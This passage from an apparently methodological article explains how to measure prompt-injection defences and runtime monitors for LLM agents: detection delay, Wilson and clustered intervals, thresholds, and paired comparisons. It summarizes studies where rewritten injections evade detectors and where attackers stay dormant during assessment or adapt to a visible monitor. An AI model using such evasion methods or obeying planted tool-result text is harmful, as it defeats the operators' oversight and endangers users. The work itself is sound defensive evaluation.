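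Itkin uses Lorden's formula to estimate a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5 = 1.3 tokens, where 3.5 is the information per token in the 33 measured features. The observed delay was 11.5 tokens, and much of the difference arose because the network's score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5. Temperature scaling can't recover the missing information, because it doesn't change the overlap between correct and hallucinated tokens. Better scores for individual tokens explained about two-thirds of the network's advantage over the linear classifier, and accumulation across tokens explained most of the rest.

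### Warning time before an attack is complete

A defence that flags an attack late may still prevent it. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that hides several pieces of code in the results of different tools. The code runs only after the agents have finished, so any flag raised while they are working is in time, provided the operator can stop the code from running.

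Fernandez Arias and colleagues recorded 2,082 runs with five language models and two sets of tools. The attack succeeded in 428 runs and failed in another 553 where at least one piece of planted text had arrived. The remaining 1,101 runs contained no planted text. The main detector uses decision trees based on statistics of the text seen so far. With its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent on runs without planted text, it flagged 99.5 percent of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left.

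Fewer than 1 percent of these flags were premature, but the detector had few chances to flag too early. Its median first flag came at the first step, so in about half of the runs or more, the first piece of planted text must already have been present at that step. The 1.1 percent false-alarm rate on the 1,101 runs without planted text is much better evidence that the detector rarely flags harmless content. The 12 remaining steps also reflect the length of the runs, which averaged 14 steps.

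Over all runs in which the attack did not succeed, the false-alarm rate was 27.6 percent. The published rates imply that the detector flagged about 80 percent of the failed attacks. Those flags are false alarms only if a failed attempt does not count as an attack.

A version of the detector trained only on complete runs shows the exchange of delay for false alarms:

| Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Median step of first flag | Failed attacks flagged | Runs without planted text flagged |
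|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 30.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 15.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 delays the median flag by 3 steps and makes the detector miss another 13 percent of successful attacks. The detector also flags far fewer failed attacks, but almost as many runs without planted text as before.

The early warning depended on superficial features of the planted text, which looked unlike ordinary tool output and made the results longer. Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the recorded runs to make the planted text look more ordinary, then retrained the detectors. At the same limit of about 1 percent false alarms, the main detector's recall fell to 65.2 percent with length information and 44.4 percent without it. A detector given only the current step had a recall of 77.8 percent with length information and 30.4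 percent without it. Evidence from earlier steps therefore improved recall overall only when the detectors had no length information.

Without length, the main detector missed more than half of the 428 successful attacks. Its median first flag came at step 6 among the attacks it flagged, but the median over all 428 is no flag.

The version trained on complete runs seems to have coped much better with the rewritten text. Without length, it flagged 98.6 percent of successful attacks, with a median delay of 10 steps. However, Fernandez Arias and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for this result, not the 1 percent limit on false alarms, so the 98.6 and 44.4 percent are not comparable. The detector also flagged only 22.3 percent of runs before the last piece had arrived. Later flags could still prevent the harm here, but they would come too late against an attack that took effect as soon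 as it was complete.

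## How much data does the report need, and what must it state?

In the invented test, the defence flagged 80 of 100 attacked runs. On another 100 runs with the same kind of attack, it might have flagged 74 or 86. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

The textbook interval for a rate p measured on n runs is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). When a defence flags none of the benign runs, p is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the testers had proved that false alarms never happen. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 independent questions, the textbook 95 percent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. For a single rate they recommend the Wilson interval or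 a Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the limits of the Wilson interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

This gives an interval of 0.71 to 0.87 for the invented defence's recall of 0.80 and 3.3 to 7.6 percent for its false-positive rate of 5 percent. If a defence flags nothing, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or 3.84/(n + 3.84).

### Zero false alarms in 485 runs

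Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, describe a defence that flags a run if the agent calls one of three fake tools set as traps, sends out a planted fake credential, or uses a value, such as a bank account number, that is not on an approved list. To measure false alarms, they ran all 97 AgentDojo user tasks five times each with GPT-4o-mini and no attacks. The defence flagged none of the 485 runs, and they report an interval of 0 to 0.79 percent for the false-alarm rate.

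That upper limit, 3.84/488.84, assumes 485 independent runs. But if a task involves a legitimate payment to an account missing from the approved list, the defence will probably flag all five repeats. If repeats of a task always agree, the test contains only 97 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to 3.84/100.84, or 3.8 percent.

Most tests lie between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses to measure how consistent agents are, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. With m runs per task, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate by 1 + (m − 1) × correlation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses this factor, known as the design effect, to work out how many more items a clustered test needs. Dividing 485 by it gives the approximate number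 of independent runs that the test is worth:

| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit with no flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 243 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 162 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 97 | 3.8% |

A test with no flags gives no information about the correlation, so 3.8 percent is the safer limit for new tasks. The 0.8 percent limit would suit a reader who only wants to know how often the defence would flag the same 97 tasks if the agent ran them again.

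Rassul and Rashid measured false alarms with only one of their four models. They also note that the approved list must be complete for each environment, so readers can infer little from the result about an operator whose list has gaps.

### Resample tasks, not runs

When a test produces flags, testers can estimate the uncertainty in the flag rate with a cluster bootstrap. They draw 97 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keep all five runs of each task drawn, and calculate the rate. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the rates form the confidence interval.

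Suppose a defence flags 10 of the 485 runs, or 2.1 percent. Treating all runs as independent gives a Wilson interval of 1.1 to 3.8 percent. If the ten flags come from all five repeats of two tasks, the evidence is 2 flagged tasks out of 97, and the interval widens to 0.6 to 7.2 percent.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method on 15 tasks with five repeats each. It rejected Wilson intervals over the individual attempts because they would typically have been about 1.5 times narrower. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

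Extra repeats are a poor substitute for extra tasks. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. By his formula, collecting five answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by 53 percent, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than 67 percent. Asking five times as many questions once each would reduce it by 80 percent.

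The cluster bootstrap also has a weakness in small tests. If no run has a flag, every resample also has none, and the interval again has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals and intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors were both too narrow in small samples. With clustered data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size they tried. For a test with few or no flags, a Wilson interval with the number of tasks as n is a simple and cautious alternative.

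Attacks can form clusters too. Abbasi and colleagues resampled their AgentDojo runs by user task, which left 117 clusters for 2,686 runs. The same runs have only 30 attacker goals, and nearly all the hijacked runs contain one of five fixed phrases. Resampling user tasks doesn't show how recall would change with a sixth phrase. If a tester fills one template with 100 different account numbers, no interval can show how the defence would handle another template. A report should therefore give the number of templates and the recall on each.

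Rassul and Rashid designed attacks to evade their defence and report that none did so on the two commercial models, which were used in 858 of the 1,728 runs. But GPT-5-mini refused every attack and GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 43 runs, so the claim rests on those 43. If those runs were independent, the true evasion rate could be as high as 8 percent. Each attack ran in three languages with three repeats, so the 43 runs could come from as few as five different attacks, which would raise the upper limit to 43 percent.

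### Telling 1 percent from 0.1 percent

With a recall of 0.80 and a 1 percent attack rate, precision is 0.45 if the false-positive rate is 1 percent and 0.89 if it is 0.1 percent. To tell the two apart, a tester can require the upper Wilson limit to be below 1 percent. The table shows how many flags this allows and how often a defence with a true rate of 0.1 percent would pass:

| Independent benign runs | Flags allowed | Chance that the 0.1% defence passes |
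|---|---|---|
| 381 | 0 | 68% |
| 563 | 1 | 89% |
| 726 | 2 | 96% |

In each row, a defence with a true rate of 1 percent would pass only about 2 percent of the time. A tester therefore needs roughly 700 different benign tasks. AgentDojo's 97 tasks are too few, even if the agent repeats them many times.

Ruling out 1 percent is easier than measuring 0.1 percent. Ten flags in 10,000 independent runs give an interval of 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

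Testers can estimate precision at a low attack rate without making attacks rare in the test. An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacked runs until the attack rate was 2 percent. For one detector, discarding runs made the interval for average precision 2.46 times wider than the interval from keeping every run and adjusting the weights.

### Percentiles of the delay

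High percentiles of the detection delay depend on very few runs. With 20 detections, the two or three slowest determine the estimated 90th percentile. There is also a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) that all 20 delays fall below the true 90th percentile, so even the slowest isn't a safe upper limit for it. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, a two-sided 95 percent interval needs at least 36 detections for the 90th percentile, 72 for the 95th and 368 for the 99th.

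The share of attacks flagged within a given number of steps is easier to estimate, because it is a proportion and a Wilson interval applies. In the invented test, 65 of 100 attacks have a valid flag within 2 steps, which gives an interval of 55 to 74 percent.

### Fix the threshold on separate data

Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results makes any defence look better. Suppose a defence outputs random numbers and the tester picks the threshold with the largest gap between recall and the false-positive rate. In a test with ten attacked and ten benign runs, that gap will be 0.23 on average, even though the defence cannot tell the two kinds of run apart.

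Testers should therefore set the threshold on other runs and leave it unchanged in the test. They still need to remeasure the false-positive rate. If they aim for 1 percent by setting the threshold at the fourth-highest score of 400 separate benign runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.2 percent.

The separate runs also have to resemble those in the test. In the held-out domains, Abbasi and colleagues' behaviour-and-tools detector flagged 50 to 72 percent of the benign runs and hard negatives at its old threshold. They then reset the threshold on 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain to restore the original share of flagged runs, which lowered the detector's average false-positive rate to between 22 and 31 percent. Resetting the threshold on local data can restore the number of alerts, but it doesn't improve the order of the scores. When attacks made up 2 percent of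 runs, the same method reduced the sequence detector's recall to between 12 and 27 percent.

Testers can also fix their predictions in advance. Before running AlignmentCheck, Abbasi and colleagues registered a digital fingerprint of their analysis plan. They predicted that the whole interval for AlignmentCheck's precision at a 2 percent attack rate would lie below 0.5 on both benchmarks. The prediction held with Llama, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 the interval on AgentDojo reached 0.59. Because they had registered the prediction, readers can see that it partly failed.

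### Comparing two defences

Suppose a second defence flags 88 of the 100 attacked runs, compared with 80 for the first, but also flags 9 percent of the benign runs instead of 5 percent. The second defence may be better, or it may just have a lower threshold. To find out, testers should set both thresholds on the same benign runs, kept separate from the test runs, aiming for the same false-positive rate. They should then apply both defences to the same test runs. The observed false-positive rates will still differ a little, so the report should give both. Testers should compare delay curves in the same way.

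Suppose the recalls are still 0.80 and 0.88 at matched thresholds, and that both defences flag 78 of the attacked runs, the first alone flags 2, the second alone flags 10, and neither flags the other 10. If the defences were equally good, each of the 12 runs on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur 3.9 percent of the time. If the pairing were ignored, the calculated chance of such a difference would be about 12 percent. Miller recommends pairing because it removes the variation that comes from some items being harder than others for both systems.

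When testers compare many defences, some will appear to differ by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, takes a table with one row per test item, calculates intervals, and corrects for this when comparing several systems.

### When attackers adapt

Intervals for recall apply to new attacks of the kinds in the test. An attacker who finds one wording that the defence misses can keep using it, which would reduce recall on that attacker's injections to zero. The interval for the false-positive rate is more reliable, because ordinary users don't try to trigger false alarms.

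*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* proves a more general limit. Suppose that an attacker stays inactive during an assessment, can tell when it has ended, and still has access afterwards. Suppose also that nobody can revoke the approval. The assessment then produces the same data as it would without an attacker, so any test that approves clean systems will approve this one equally often. The expected number of additional harmful events is at least

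H(v − p)(1 − γ),

where H is the number of unmonitored tasks after approval, v is the rate of harmful events during the attack, p is the rate without it, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that a clean system passes. With 1,000 tasks, rates of 50 and 1 percent, and a 95 percent chance of passing, this is 466 events. A stricter test doesn't lower the number if clean systems still pass as often.

In an experiment on AgentDojo's banking tasks, all 48 assessments ended in approval. After each one, the agent did four more tasks with injections and four without. The agent achieved the attacker's goal in 96 of the 192 tasks with injections and in none of the 191 usable tasks without them.

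The same paper therefore proposes a test to run during use. The operator chooses a reference rate p₀, which must be at least as high as the chance of a harmful event without an attack. After t tasks with K harmful events, the monitor calculates

M = average over r of (r/p₀)^K × ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K),

where r takes H evenly spaced values between p₀ and 1, and H is now the number of tasks to be monitored. Each term compares how well a higher rate r explains the events with how well p₀ does. The monitor permanently stops the agent when M reaches 1/α. The chance of ever stopping an unattacked agent during the H tasks is then at most α, although the monitor checks after every task. Recalculating an ordinary 95 percent interval after every task would not give this protection.

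With H = 100 and both p₀ and α at 5 percent, the monitor stops the agent when M reaches 20. If the agent is still running after ten tasks, M is about 1.3 with two harmful events, 9 with three and 100 with four, so the fourth event would stop it. The paper also proves that, whatever the attacker does, the number of events can exceed what the reference rate allows by at most 26 over 100 tasks and 87 over 1,000. These limits offer little protection if each event is an irreversible payment.

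In a live experiment, a language model directed the attacks and could see the monitor's rule and current value. Over 24 tasks, the monitor reduced the average number of violations from 12.0 to 3.8, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks from 24 to 12.2. The violation rate per completed task therefore fell proportionally less, from 50 to 31 percent. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 sequences without attacks, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7.4 percent.

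The monitor needs a trustworthy count of harmful events, for example from checks of account balances. If an operator counts the defence's own flags instead, attacks the defence misses will never raise M.

### A specimen report

The example below uses the invented test and adds two more invented details, the division of benign runs into two pools and the source of the threshold. All intervals are 95 percent Wilson intervals and assume independent runs.

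| Entry | Specimen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One run; 500 different tasks, run once each | Rates depend on the unit, and repeats add less evidence |
| Labels | Attacked: contains a planted injection, obeyed or not | Failed attacks can change every rate |
| Attacks | 100 injections with no shared template; attackers did not adapt | Limits what recall covers |
| Benign pools | 300 ordinary runs, 100 hard negatives | False alarms depend on the mix |
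| Defence mode | Logs every score, blocks nothing | Later events stay visible |
| Threshold | Flags at 0.7 or above | Ties can change the counts |
| Source of threshold | 1,000 other benign runs, target 5%, fixed before the test | Avoids fitting to the test |
| Counts | 80 true positives, 20 misses, 20 false positives, 380 true negatives | Lets readers recalculate |
| Recall | 80/100 = 0.80 (0.71–0.87) | Shows how many attacks the defence finds |
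| False-positive rate, all | 20/400 = 5.0% (3.3–7.6%) | Needed for precision in use |
| Ordinary runs | 6/300 = 2.0% (0.9–4.3%) | Applies to routine work |
| Hard negatives | 14/100 = 14% (8.5–22%) | Shows the effect of attack-like content |

Precision needs several attack rates because the operator's own is unknown. The ranges combine the least and most favourable ends of the intervals for recall and the overall false-positive rate:

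| Attack rate | Precision | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the test) | 0.80 | 0.70–0.87 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.33–0.58 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.009–0.026 |

The calibration table includes unflagged runs, so that confident misses are visible, and converts each score to a lower attack rate:

| Score | Attacked runs | Share attacked | Chance of attack at a 1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
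| 0.9 | 45 of 50 | 0.90 (0.79–0.96) | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 35 of 50 | 0.70 (0.56–0.81) | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 20 of 400 | 0.05 (0.03–0.08) | 0.002 |

Delay is in steps from the agent's reading of the injection. The shares are of all 100 attacked runs, so that misses count:

| First flag | Share of attacked runs |
|---|---|
| At the reading | 45% (36–55%) |
| Within 2 steps | 65% (55–74%) |
| Within 8 steps | 77% (68–84%) |
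| Before the reading (premature) | 3% (1–8%) |
| Never (missed) | 20% (13–29%) |
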